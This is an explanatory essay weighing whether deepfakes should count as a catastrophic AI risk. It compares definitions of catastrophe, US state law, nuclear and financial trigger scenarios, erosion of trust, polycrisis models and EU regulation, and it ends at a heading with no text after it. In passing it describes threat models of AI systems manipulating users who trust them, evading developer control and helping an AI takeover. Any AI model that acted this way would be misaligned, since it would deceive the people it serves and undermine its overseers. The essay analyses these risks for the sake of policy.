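# Deepfakes and catastrophic risk: the case for and against, and how views of AI catastrophe have changed since 2023

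## What deepfake harms are, and what counts as a catastrophe

A deepfake is an image, audio recording or video that someone has made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) to show something that did not happen. Examples include a phone call in a chief executive's cloned voice and footage of a bombing that never took place. People already use deepfakes for fraud, sexual abuse and political deception. Those who worry about the worst outcomes of AI mostly worry about engineered pandemics, new weapons and AI systems that slip out of human control, and they disagree about whether deepfakes belong on the same list. Part of the disagreement is about the word "catastrophe", which one philosopher reserves for the ruin of humanity's whole future and two American states apply to an incident with 51 deaths.

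### What makes something a deepfake

*Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) places deepfakes at the far end of a scale of editing. At the near end, cropping a photograph or adjusting its colours changes its look but not its content. Further along, erasing a banner or thinning out a crowd alters the impression of an event without inventing anyone's words or presence. Deepfakes, which include face swaps, altered lip movements, cloned voices and video generated from a written description, can make people appear to say or do things they never did. As a working test, the paper requires that the result be plausible enough to create a false impression of "who did what, when, or where" and that AI materially helped to make it. The boundary is blurry in practice because makers mix AI generation with ordinary retouching.

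Making a face swap usually takes five stages. The maker collects pictures of the target in varied poses and lighting. Software finds and aligns the face in each picture. A model then learns to reproduce the target's appearance under new expressions and movements, and generates new frames, which must match their neighbours in lighting and lip motion. Finally, the maker blends, colour-matches and re-encodes the result, which also hides many of the obvious traces. Two designs are especially common. A generative adversarial network trains two programs against each other, one producing fakes and the other learning to distinguish them from real samples. A diffusion model learns how noise gradually degrades real pictures, then runs that process backwards. Some systems need training on one particular person, while general-purpose models let a user easily fabricate many different people and scenes.

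Several related terms are easy to confuse with "deepfake". Synthetic media is any text, image, audio or video made wholly or partly by AI, whether or not it deceives anyone. A cheap fake is deceptive media made without AI, such as real footage that has been slowed down or given a false caption. Misinformation is false content that people spread, whether or not they intend to deceive, and disinformation is misinformation spread with intent to deceive.

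### Four kinds of harm

Sexual abuse fits the usual definition least well. It consists of putting a real person into a sexual image without consent, or making sexual images of a child. The person shown is humiliated even if every viewer knows the image is fake, so detection software and warning labels, which help viewers recognize fakes, do little for the victim.

Fraud and impersonation work only if someone believes the fake, though often only one person has to, and only for a few minutes. In the standard case, a criminal imitates an executive on a voice or video call and authorises a money transfer. Gazis and colleagues also mention fake health professionals giving false medical advice. Financial losses are the easiest deepfake harm to count, which matters when people compare harms with a threshold set in dollars.

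Political and wartime deception uses fabricated statements and events. The target may be a whole electorate or a single officer who hears a false order in a familiar voice.

The last kind of harm is loss of trust in genuine evidence. Gazis and colleagues separate two mechanisms. One is a gradual erosion of trust, in which it becomes easier for anyone to dismiss authentic recordings as possible AI. The other is the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. A politician can benefit from it without anybody making a deepfake, as long as the public knows deepfakes exist. Faking a recording is also easier than thoroughly authenticating one, so doubt is easier to create than to remove. Researchers who study the wider problem use the term epistemic security for a society's ability to form accurate shared beliefs and act on them in time.

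The literature on AI risk rarely groups these four kinds of harm together. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports expert ratings of 24 risks from a standard taxonomy, none of which is deepfakes as such. The taxonomy places impersonation and humiliating sexual imagery under fraud and scams, child sexual abuse material under toxic content, and propaganda under disinformation and influence at scale. The decay of shared reality has its own category, but the description concerns personalised misinformation and filter bubbles and does not mention doubt about genuine recordings. The category "false or misleading information" covers only falsehoods that AI systems produce inadvertently.

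### Four definitions of catastrophe

The strictest definition comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) adopts this definition. Extinction is the clearest case, and Ord's other examples are an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes Ord's further condition that a catastrophe is "a single decisive event", so a combination of events that is merely bad in total does not qualify.

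Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which anonymous experts see each other's reasons and may revise their answers. The 272 participants rated only risks within their expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was in the five years to September 2030. The researchers described each level in ten areas of harm. They defined catastrophic harm as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a one-in-ten chance of causing catastrophic harm in that period if nobody adds new safeguards.

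The intangible anchors matter most for deepfakes. At the top level, they include "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" and a "global breakdown of truth and trust", such as civil wars and an inability to discern facts. Nationwide disinformation with social unrest counts as "severe", one step below catastrophic. Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns count as "minor", two steps below severe. On this scale, a deepfake that disrupts one national election would fall far short of a catastrophe.

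American state law sets a much lower threshold and attaches conditions to it. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

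The two statutes now define "catastrophic risk" in almost the same words, as a comparison of AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the Californian text, with the amended bill from the New York State Senate shows. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property damage or losses of more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

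- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, including theft by false pretense (obtaining property by deception);
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Both laws exclude risks from information already public in substantially similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share value also does not count as a loss of property, so a fake video that cut a company's market value by billions of dollars would not meet the test on that ground.

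Deepfakes are most likely to meet the definition through extortion or theft by false pretense, but only in narrow circumstances. If an AI agent cloned a voice on its own initiative and used it to trick a bank into handing over more than $1 billion, the theft would seem to qualify. If a criminal directed the same model to do this, a human would be overseeing it, so on a plain reading the loss would fall outside the definition. The laws also apply only to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so they don't cover a program built only to swap faces or clone voices, however much damage its users do.

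Legal duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. In both states, a developer with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks as the statute defines them. The framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when they appear. Some developers voluntarily include harmful manipulation, meaning large-scale, damaging changes in people's beliefs or behaviour caused by AI. This category is closer to political deepfakes than anything on the statutory list.

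| Definition | Size of harm | Must it come from one event? | Kinds of harm that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's existential catastrophe | Destruction of humanity's long-term potential | Yes, a single decisive event | Extinction, unrecoverable collapse, permanent dystopian dictatorship |
| Rubric of Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale intangible harm | No such condition; five-year period | Ten areas, including physical harm, financial loss, rights, democratic norms, privacy and malicious content |
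| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes, a single incident | Death, injury and property loss, and only through the listed conduct |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Yes, a single incident | Same as SB 53 |

### Three choices behind the answer

An obvious choice in defining a catastrophe is how high to set the threshold. The state laws set it at 50 casualties or $1 billion, and the rubric at 1 million deaths or $100 billion. The rubric's threshold is therefore 20,000 times higher for people but only 100 times higher for money. Saeri and colleagues point out that an earlier forecasting tournament used 800 million deaths. The state laws' figures work out to $20 million per casualty, and the rubric's to $100,000 per death. Nobody proposed these as exchange rates, but they mean that under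 the rubric a harm that mainly costs money, such as fraud, reaches the catastrophic level far more easily than one that mainly kills. Saeri and colleagues doubt that their anchors are equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

Whether harms may be added up over time matters at least as much for deepfakes, because their victims are many and scattered. Suppose that a gang uses cloned voices to take $3 billion from 200,000 people in a year. No single call comes close to $1 billion, and neither statute defines "incident" in a way that would clearly join the calls together. An earlier draft of SB 53 counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* records, and a year-long fraud is fairly obviously a scheme. The first version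 of the RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had no single-incident wording. It also covered any unsupervised conduct by a model that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how the amendment replaced that version's "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk". Both states lowered the casualty threshold from about 100 to about 50, but their final rules make dispersed harm harder to count.

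Saeri and colleagues allow more adding up. In pilot tests they raised the financial bar from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already do more than $10 billion of damage a year, and a yearly total is a sum over many separate events. The gang's $3 billion would land in the "severe" band, which runs from $100 million to $10 billion. (The change left the range between $10 billion and $100 billion in no band at all.)

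Definitions of catastrophe also differ on whether intangible damage counts. A president could be recorded ordering the arrest of opponents, claim that the genuine recording is a deepfake, and convince enough of the country that elections stop. If nobody died and no property was lost, this would not qualify under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, whose references to "intangible" property do not cover public trust in evidence. Under the rubric, an authoritarian takeover in one country is severe, and it becomes catastrophic if democracy collapses globally. Ord's definition would include the takeover only if it destroyed humanity's long-term prospects, which a decade of dictatorship in one country would not do.

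### Catastrophe, cause and risk factor

Even if people agreed on a threshold for catastrophe, the sentence "deepfakes are a catastrophic risk" would still be ambiguous, because "risk" has several meanings. Kasirzadeh lists four: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, the probability of the event, and its expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the harm.

If a faked recording of a head of state ordering a launch led to a nuclear war, the war would be the catastrophe and the recording would be one of its causes. Officials might also broadcast a genuine denial that the other side disbelieved because years of deepfakes had made people distrust recordings. That distrust would be a risk factor, something that makes a catastrophe more likely or worse without being the catastrophe itself. A risk factor can matter a great deal. If distrust raised the yearly chance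 of a war that would kill 100 million people by 0.1 percentage points, it would add an expected 100,000 deaths a year. The 0.1 figure is invented, so this isn't evidence that deepfakes are an important risk factor, and someone would have to estimate the real increase before calling them one.

Two further terms describe how smaller harms might add up to a disaster. Kasirzadeh calls a risk "accumulative" when many lesser disruptions gradually weaken a society until some trigger causes a collapse it cannot recover from, and offers this as an alternative to Ord's single decisive event. Bales uses "polycrisis" for several harms, disinformation among them, that interact to do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Bales allows that these interacting harms might either cause a catastrophe or constitute one. This distinction matters for loss of trust. A worldwide inability to tell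 fact from fabrication is a catastrophe in itself under the rubric of Saeri and colleagues, but under Ord's definition it is at most a cause or a risk factor unless it permanently destroys humanity's potential.

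## How fake media could lead to catastrophe: the causal arguments

Arguments that deepfakes could lead to catastrophe differ mainly in how many fakes they involve. A single well-timed fake might start a war or a financial panic, while years of fakes might leave people unable to agree on what is happening. Several writers worry less about fakes alone than about how the resulting distrust would combine with cyberattacks, new weapons and other harms from AI.

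### One fake at the wrong moment

*How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, applies the trigger argument to nuclear weapons. American and Russian forces can launch on warning, as soon as sensors detect incoming missiles, which leaves a leader minutes to judge whether an attack is real. An American president can order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone, and nobody can recall a missile after launch. Officials trying to confirm a warning check satellite data, but also foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and foreign news. A deepfake could reach officials through these public sources, or a president could see it on a phone. It might make a Russian missile test look like the start of an attack, or a Chinese live-fire exercise look like an assault on an American ally.

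A fake could cause a nuclear war in this way only if six conditions held in sequence. The table gives an invented probability for each condition in one serious crisis between nuclear-armed states, assuming the earlier conditions hold.

| Condition | Illustrative probability | Running product | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone makes and releases a convincing, relevant fake | 90% | 90% | Wartime examples exist |
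| A decision-maker sees it | 50% | 45% | Examples exist |
| The decision-maker believes it at first | 20% | 9% | Some, but hard to prove |
| Nobody corrects it before the decision | 10% | 0.9% | Depends on the time available |
| The decision-maker orders military action because of it | 20% | 0.18% | Conjecture |
| The action escalates to nuclear war | 5% | 0.009% | Conjecture |

The result is about a 1 in 11,000 chance of nuclear war per crisis. With two such crises a year for 50 years, the chance of at least one nuclear war from this cause would be just under 1%. If such a war killed 100 million people, the expected toll would be about 9,000 deaths per crisis.

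The result is very sensitive to the guesses. Suppose the leader believes the fake 40% of the time, it goes uncorrected 30% of the time, and a deceived leader acts on it 40% of the time. These figures seem plausible, but together they multiply the risk by 12 and bring the 50-year figure to about 10%. The middle conditions also tend to occur together, because a leader with no time to think is more likely to believe a fake and to act before anyone corrects it. Estimating each step as if conditions were calm will therefore make the result too low.

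Evidence for the early steps is reasonably good. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that deepfakes have misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. However, sharing an image is weak evidence that a leader believes it, and much weaker evidence that the leader would order an attack because of it.

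The time available for checking varies enormously. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes nuclear use as the end of a complex process with many interdependent systems, in which leaders may have minutes under launch on warning and days or weeks otherwise. AI Frontiers puts the traditional window for verifying a strike and choosing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. Hypersonic weapons could cut it to under ten minutes, because they manoeuvre around sensors and get much closer before anyone detects them.

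A fake video cannot make radar and infrared satellites detect a missile attack, so a leader who sees alarming footage while the sensors show nothing has a good reason to wait. However, Lin (2025) argues in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, a set of slides for the Pugwash disarmament conferences, that nuclear command has never been completely isolated from the rest of the world. It shares communications with conventional forces, relies on some commercial satellites, and serves leaders whose own sources of information may be corrupted.

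Lin's reply shows how a fake could get in, but not how it would remain believable once checked against the sensors. The more credible danger is probably a fake that arrives alongside a real but ambiguous event, such as an unannounced missile test, and determines how people interpret it. A fake could also prompt a conventional strike or a higher state of alert, which the other side would then see on its own sensors as a genuine threat. The Irregular Warfare Center, an American military research centre, argues that disinformation in a crisis can do harm even if nobody believes it. A commander who cannot rule out a report may disperse aircraft or raise readiness.

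Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, makes the wider case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*. He argues that language models require so little expertise to use that many more people can now corrupt the information around a crisis, including people whom neither government controls. The article's hypothetical scenarios involve Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that sets off a crisis in Europe (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). They illustrate how escalation might happen but provide no estimate of how often it would.

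Much of Dumbacher's article concerns a separate danger, that AI software interpreting early-warning data could report an attack that isn't happening, without anyone making a deepfake. But Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that faster analysis of sensor data might also give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. Dumbacher's proposed remedies would mostly allow more time for checking. They include a required period for intelligence officers to validate the information behind a decision, and consultation with congressional leaders before a first strike. Dumbacher thinks the United States can put accuracy ahead of speed because it could still retaliate after absorbing an attack.

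Faster checking wouldn't help if the leader already knew that the recording was fake. Drollette (2026), in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, recounts Polina Sinovets's argument that in autumn 2022 Vladimir Putin knowingly used deepfakes and other disinformation to justify a possible Russian nuclear strike in advance. The false story was that Ukraine would set off a "dirty bomb", an explosive that scatters radioactive material. Deepfakes could make such a pretext more persuasive, but governments have justified wars without them. Before the Iraq war of 2003, the American government made claims about weapons of mass destruction that turned out to be false.

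A fake could start a financial panic through a similar chain. If someone released footage of an explosion or a recording of a bank's chief executive admitting insolvency, automated trading systems could sell within seconds, and falling prices would cause further selling. Kasirzadeh describes how trading systems that react to one another could produce such a cascade. Prices should recover from a fake explosion once reporters reach the site. A bank run is more worrying because it can make the false claim of insolvency true. A depositor who knows that the recording is fake may still withdraw money for fear that others will believe it, and enough withdrawals can bring down a sound bank. This would become a catastrophe only if the run spread to other banks faster than central banks could lend to them. That last step is conjecture, and it depends far more on the state of the banking system than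 on the quality of the fake.

### Losing a shared picture of the world

The erosion argument does not depend on any particular fake succeeding. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) starts with AI systems that write personalised falsehoods for millions of people at once. Some people will come to trust a chatbot as a friend, and whoever controls the chatbot can use that trust and the personal details it has gathered to influence them. People who no longer know whom to trust then withdraw into like-minded groups and treat any outside information as a possible lie. Eventually they lose the ability to cooperate on common problems, including the risks of AI.

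Hendrycks and colleagues also describe an outcome with too much central control. People tired of falsehoods might rely on a handful of trusted sources, whose owners could then decide what everyone hears. Governments might build "fact-checking" AIs that correct common errors accurately but lie about human rights abuses. Combined with mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, this control over information could let a small group hold power permanently. A dictatorship usually becomes vulnerable when the dictator dies, but AI systems could carry on running it.

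This permanent hold on power could turn lost trust into an existential catastrophe in Toby Ord's sense. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes the failure of democratic institutions under sustained AI disinformation as catastrophic, meaning that roughly a tenth of humanity suffers but recovery remains possible. Making the hold on power permanent depends in large part on surveillance and weapons, which leaves a smaller role for disinformation. The role of deepfakes is smaller still, since Hendrycks and colleagues are mostly concerned with persuasive conversation, and a chatbot can mislead a lonely user without faking any recording.

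Faked recordings matter more for their effect on the value of evidence, and this argument doesn't depend on people being gullible. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10% chance that a minister takes bribes. If the minister is guilty, there is a 20% chance that an incriminating recording will surface. If the minister is innocent, there is a 0.1% chance that someone will release a convincing fake. The probability that the minister is guilty and a recording surfaces is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the probability that the minister is innocent and a fake is released is 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009. A voter who hears the recording should therefore be about 96% sure that the minister is guilty.

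Now suppose that cheap tools raise the chance of a fake from 0.1% to 5%. The figure for an innocent minister becomes 0.045, and the same recording justifies only about 31% confidence. The voter has reasoned correctly and believed nothing false, but the recording has lost most of its value, and a guilty minister can collect the liar's dividend. (All the inputs are invented.)

One weakness of this example is that the voter has only the recording. A newspaper could examine the original file, question the person who made it and look for other witnesses. These checks might bring the chance of a fake back down to nearly its old level. In *Pyrite or Panic?*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Wilde (2025) therefore looks to institutions rather than digital tools as a backstop.

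But institutions can do this only for people who trust them. Dumbacher worries that policymakers will believe what they see on their own devices over intelligence assessments, and Drollette notes that disinformation is especially hard to counter when it comes from people in power. Kasirzadeh adds that synthetic messages can imitate friends and relatives, which undermines trust in the personal contacts people turn to when they distrust official sources.

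It is well established that people can produce tailored falsehoods cheaply and that some users grow attached to chatbots. The claim that this will leave society unable to cooperate is much more speculative. Trust in institutions also falls for reasons unrelated to AI, such as corruption and partisan hostility, so even a severe loss of shared reality wouldn't show that deepfakes had caused much of it.

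### Distrust combined with other harms

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make the more limited claim that damage to the information ecosystem is a risk factor for other disasters, especially those in which the public's behaviour affects the outcome. Their clearest case is a pandemic, where quarantine, masks and vaccination all depend on people trusting the authorities. On climate change, politicians and the public have to agree on the danger before they can act. More generally, polarised voters elect representatives who refuse to compromise, so laws to address threats of all kinds become harder to pass.

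The pandemic case has some support, since false claims about vaccines circulated widely during COVID-19. But deepfakes played little part in spreading them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen observe that successful disinformation campaigns had relied chiefly on cheap fakes, and they see the ease of those successes as a reason to expect worse from AI. It could equally suggest that better fakes would add little. They also say they aren't trying to assess AI's net effect, which would have to include its help in developing vaccines or spotting outbreaks.

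Even a small loss of competence can matter when institutions normally catch most problems. In a hypothetical example, governments face 200 dangerous events a year, such as laboratory leaks, intrusions into power grids and border clashes, and miss 10% of them, leaving 20 unhandled. If confusion and distrust raise that share to 15%, 30 go unhandled. The number of unhandled events rises by half, although the success rate falls only from 90% to 85%.

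Bales builds the polycrisis model from three claims:

- HARMS: AI will cause several kinds of harm that it is useful to consider separately, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, wider access to biological weapons, unemployment and concentrated wealth.
- INTERACTION: these harms will make one another much worse.
- CATASTROPHE: the total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

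Bales assumes, without arguing for it, a future that resembles the present in important ways. No single actor dominates the world, change stays slow enough for humans to follow with the help of AI tools, and nobody builds an AI agent with insatiable goals. But AI keeps improving and spreads through the economy, the military and research. These assumptions describe only the starting point, and Bales allows that the interacting harms could later concentrate power to an extreme degree. Readers who expect a much faster transformation will find the model less relevant, since it leaves out the sudden seizure of power they fear most.

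INTERACTION relies mainly on four ways AI could weaken society's ability to respond to problems. Inequality could produce unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies could exhaust money, staff and public patience, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Wealthy people could shelter from the damage and lose any incentive to stop it. Finally, disinformation, including deepfakes, could leave people ignorant or divided about what the problem is.

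Suppose that, in the example above, AI also raises the number of dangerous events from 200 to 300 a year. At the old 10% miss rate, 30 events would go unhandled, 10 more than before. Distrust alone would also add 10, by raising the miss rate to 15%. With both changes, 45 events would go unhandled. That is an increase of 25, more than the 20 obtained by adding the separate effects.

That interaction is fairly small, and Bales needs the combined harm to be *much* greater than the sum. Feedback could make it that much greater. If every unhandled event leads on average to *r* further ones, the eventual total is 45/(1 − *r*), which is 90 when *r* is 0.5 and 450 when *r* is 0.9. When *r* is 1 or more, failures keep accumulating until something changes. The total therefore depends heavily on the strength of the feedback, which the model doesn't determine. Interactions can also reduce harm. Bales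 acknowledges, for example, that dramatic AI accidents might lead to stricter regulation, but sets such cases aside because the paper is about how things could go badly wrong.

CATASTROPHE is the least secure of the three claims. Bales suggests that interacting harms could lead to extreme concentration of power, to a gradual handover of decisions to AI systems that serve narrow interests, or to an easier AI takeover. Disinformation contributes by making it harder for institutions to notice and resist these developments. Bales calls all these pathways speculative and does not claim that a polycrisis is likely. He compares the paper to NASA's modelling of how a mission might fail, and aims to show only that the possibility deserves further study. The paper probably achieves this modest aim, but the model would need far more support before anyone could use it to rank deepfakes against engineered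 pandemics.

Kasirzadeh describes a similar scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and misinformation have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated many jobs, surveillance has spread, and household devices are easy to hack. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Years of manipulated media have left people too suspicious of one another to restore order. Governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

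In this scenario, the cyberattack is the trigger, and deepfakes only make recovery harder. It's difficult to tell how much harder, since simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be disastrous even if people had reliable news. On the accumulative hypothesis, damage begins in particular sectors and compounds where they depend on each other. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the "decisive" hypothesis, on which one superintelligent system spreads its control through everything connected to it and meets no effective resistance.

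Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can quickly become global, as COVID-19 showed. Interconnection explains why a collapse would spread, but not why nobody would ever rebuild, which an existential catastrophe also requires. Grey and Segerie cite an earlier argument that unrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely unlikely. The accumulative hypothesis looks stronger as an account of very large but recoverable disasters, and Kasirzadeh mentions a weaker version that concerns catastrophic rather than existential risk.

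Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects well enough to predict a collapse. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring critical thresholds and running simulations to test and refine the hypothesis. The proposed thresholds remain conjecture until somebody runs those simulations and checks them against past crises.

### Why more fakes may not mean more deception

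Several of these arguments assume that cheaper fakes will deceive or confuse many more people. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) dispute this in *Misinformation reloaded?*, arguing that falsehoods were already cheap and plentiful before generative AI and that most went unnoticed. In the countries with good data, the average internet user sees very little misinformation, while a small group of very active users consumes most of it. These users are strongly partisan or have little trust in institutions. Extra supply would matter only if there were unmet demand, and they already find as much misinformation as they want.

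Attention is limited too. A fake has no effect until someone sees it, and AI doesn't give people more time to look at media. Its maker has to compete for an audience with established outlets, whose rivals would readily expose a fabrication. Simon and colleagues therefore think the main limit on fakes is how hard it is to reach people, since Photoshop could already produce convincing images.

They similarly argue that AI can improve the quality of reliable journalism as well as propaganda, and that reliable material already has a far larger audience. To tip the balance towards misinformation, AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times more than it increases the appeal of reliable content. If misleading material receives 2% of views, for example, doubling its appeal raises its share to only about 4%.

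This is a serious problem for the claim that a flood of fakes will by itself destroy shared reality. It also weakens the part of the polycrisis model that relies on disinformation, and Bales concedes that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far. But it hardly affects the trigger argument, because someone who uses a cloned voice to deceive a general or a bank manager over the phone doesn't need a mass audience or have to compete with the evening news.

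The objection is also weaker against chatbots that build relationships with their users. Simon and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote and set it aside as entirely speculative, although it is central to the argument of Hendrycks and colleagues. Simon and colleagues also relied on the fact that language models in 2023 had no direct information about their users, but assistants with a memory now do. Whoever controls a chatbot that someone consults every day already has a way to reach that person. Governments and large companies will generally have better AI than fringe propagandists, which should help them expose fakes but would also help them impose their own version of events.

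The disagreement about the liar's dividend is over its causes. Simon and colleagues accept limited evidence that politicians can benefit from calling genuine material fake. But they think success depends mainly on partisanship and existing trust in the politician, and they point out that people made such denials long before generative AI. This seems right about committed supporters, who would probably accept any excuse. The bribery example concerns an undecided voter, who should be influenced by how common convincing fakes are. Experiments on trust can help show how many people behave like that voter.

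Simon and colleagues also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that they cannot rule out larger effects elsewhere. This is a substantial gap for arguments about war, because most of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea, don't fit that description.

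## Whether the label "catastrophic" should be widened

Two officials could agree on how many people deepfakes will defraud, humiliate or mislead, and on how much deepfakes raise the chance of war, but still disagree about whether to call them a catastrophic risk, because they disagree about what the label is for. Some laws use it to determine when testing and reporting are required. In public debate, where the label has already caused confusion, people mostly use it to convey how worried others should be.

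### One word, different beliefs

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, signed it. He was surprised when newspapers reported that the signatories were warning of extinction, because he didn't think AI posed that risk. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, a blog post of June 1, 2023, he explained that he had read the sentence as a comparison. He thought AI belonged "in the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and spending as much effort on it as on future pandemics seemed to him a very low bar.

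Signing the statement is therefore weak evidence of what a signatory expects to happen. Schneier's view would count as belief in a catastrophic risk under Saeri and colleagues' rubric, because a bad pandemic can kill more than a million people, but it probably wouldn't count as belief in an existential risk. Schneier worried about catastrophes from AI and robotics because these systems act directly on the physical world and a single flaw can expose every system of the same type. This worry doesn't apply well to deepfakes, which do harm mostly by influencing what people believe.

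Loose use of the label is common, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds it on both sides of the debate. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who warns of extinction, appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, blurred similar terms when criticising such warnings. Calling deepfakes catastrophic would make the problem worse. If a poll found that most experts feared an AI catastrophe, the majority could include some who expected human extinction and others who expected a stolen election.

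### What the label would bring

The best argument for widening the label is that doing so could extend existing legal duties to deepfakes. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from their own internal use of such models. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. If legislators added deepfake fraud to the law's list of catastrophic risks, large developers would have to assess their models for it and publish summaries of the results.

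A dispute in the European Union shows that how a risk is classified can determine whether developers must assess it. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it treats as posing "systemic risk". A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how they can comply. The Code's third draft, in March 2025, required assessment of only four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It put child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent on an optional list, along with discrimination and false content.

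Child-protection and digital-rights groups, including the European branch of the Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT), objected in a joint letter that the change would move responsibility from the companies that train models to the firms that build products with them (CDT, *Civil society's urgent warning*, 2025). Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) explain in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that this matters because some image models can produce child abuse material partly because their training data contained it, and often only the developer can inspect and clean that data. Outside researchers found such material in one large dataset, LAION-5B, because its makers had published the dataset.

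This is a good argument for making developers answerable as well as users. It also answers the complaint that people already hurt are disregarded until their injuries amount to a disaster. But it doesn't depend on the label "catastrophic". A legislature could require every company that trains an image model to remove abuse material from its data, whatever the model's size.

The drafters made this division because they read the AI Act as covering risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a program that undresses people in photographs doesn't need a frontier model. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) calls this reading too narrow. The joint letter points out that the Act also mentions risks that are significant because of a model's reach. Both sides have a point. A widely used model can do great harm with an ordinary capability,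 but tests of what only the newest models can do would miss most of that harm.

The final version, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of July 2025, kept the four specified risks. One of them, harmful manipulation, now covers deception aimed at large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers", which would include a fake meant to mislead a president in a crisis. Sexual images appear only among the examples developers must draw on when identifying further risks. The Code therefore covers political deepfakes more firmly than sexual ones, although the victims of sexual deepfakes are much easier to identify.

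In *The Deepfake Blindspot in AI Governance*, a blog post for the London School of Economics, Ntow (2025) argues that regulators neglect deepfakes because they treat them as a problem of labelling and content moderation. Ntow, then a master's student in development management, calls deepfakes a "systemic risk multiplier" that makes fraud easier, undermines public health and weakens institutions that rely on verifiable proof. Ntow proposes moving deepfakes used for fraud, impersonation or large-scale misinformation from the AI Act's "limited risk" class to its "high-risk" class, which would bring mandatory controls and audits.

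Ntow is right that requiring labels on videos does little to stop a criminal who won't add one. Such a criminal won't commission an audit either, so the new duties would fall on companies that sell voice-cloning and video tools. That might still help if those companies had to verify customers or get consent from the person whose voice they copy. "High-risk" is a much lower category than "catastrophic", so Ntow could have all of these controls without anyone redefining catastrophe.

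### What a longer list would cost

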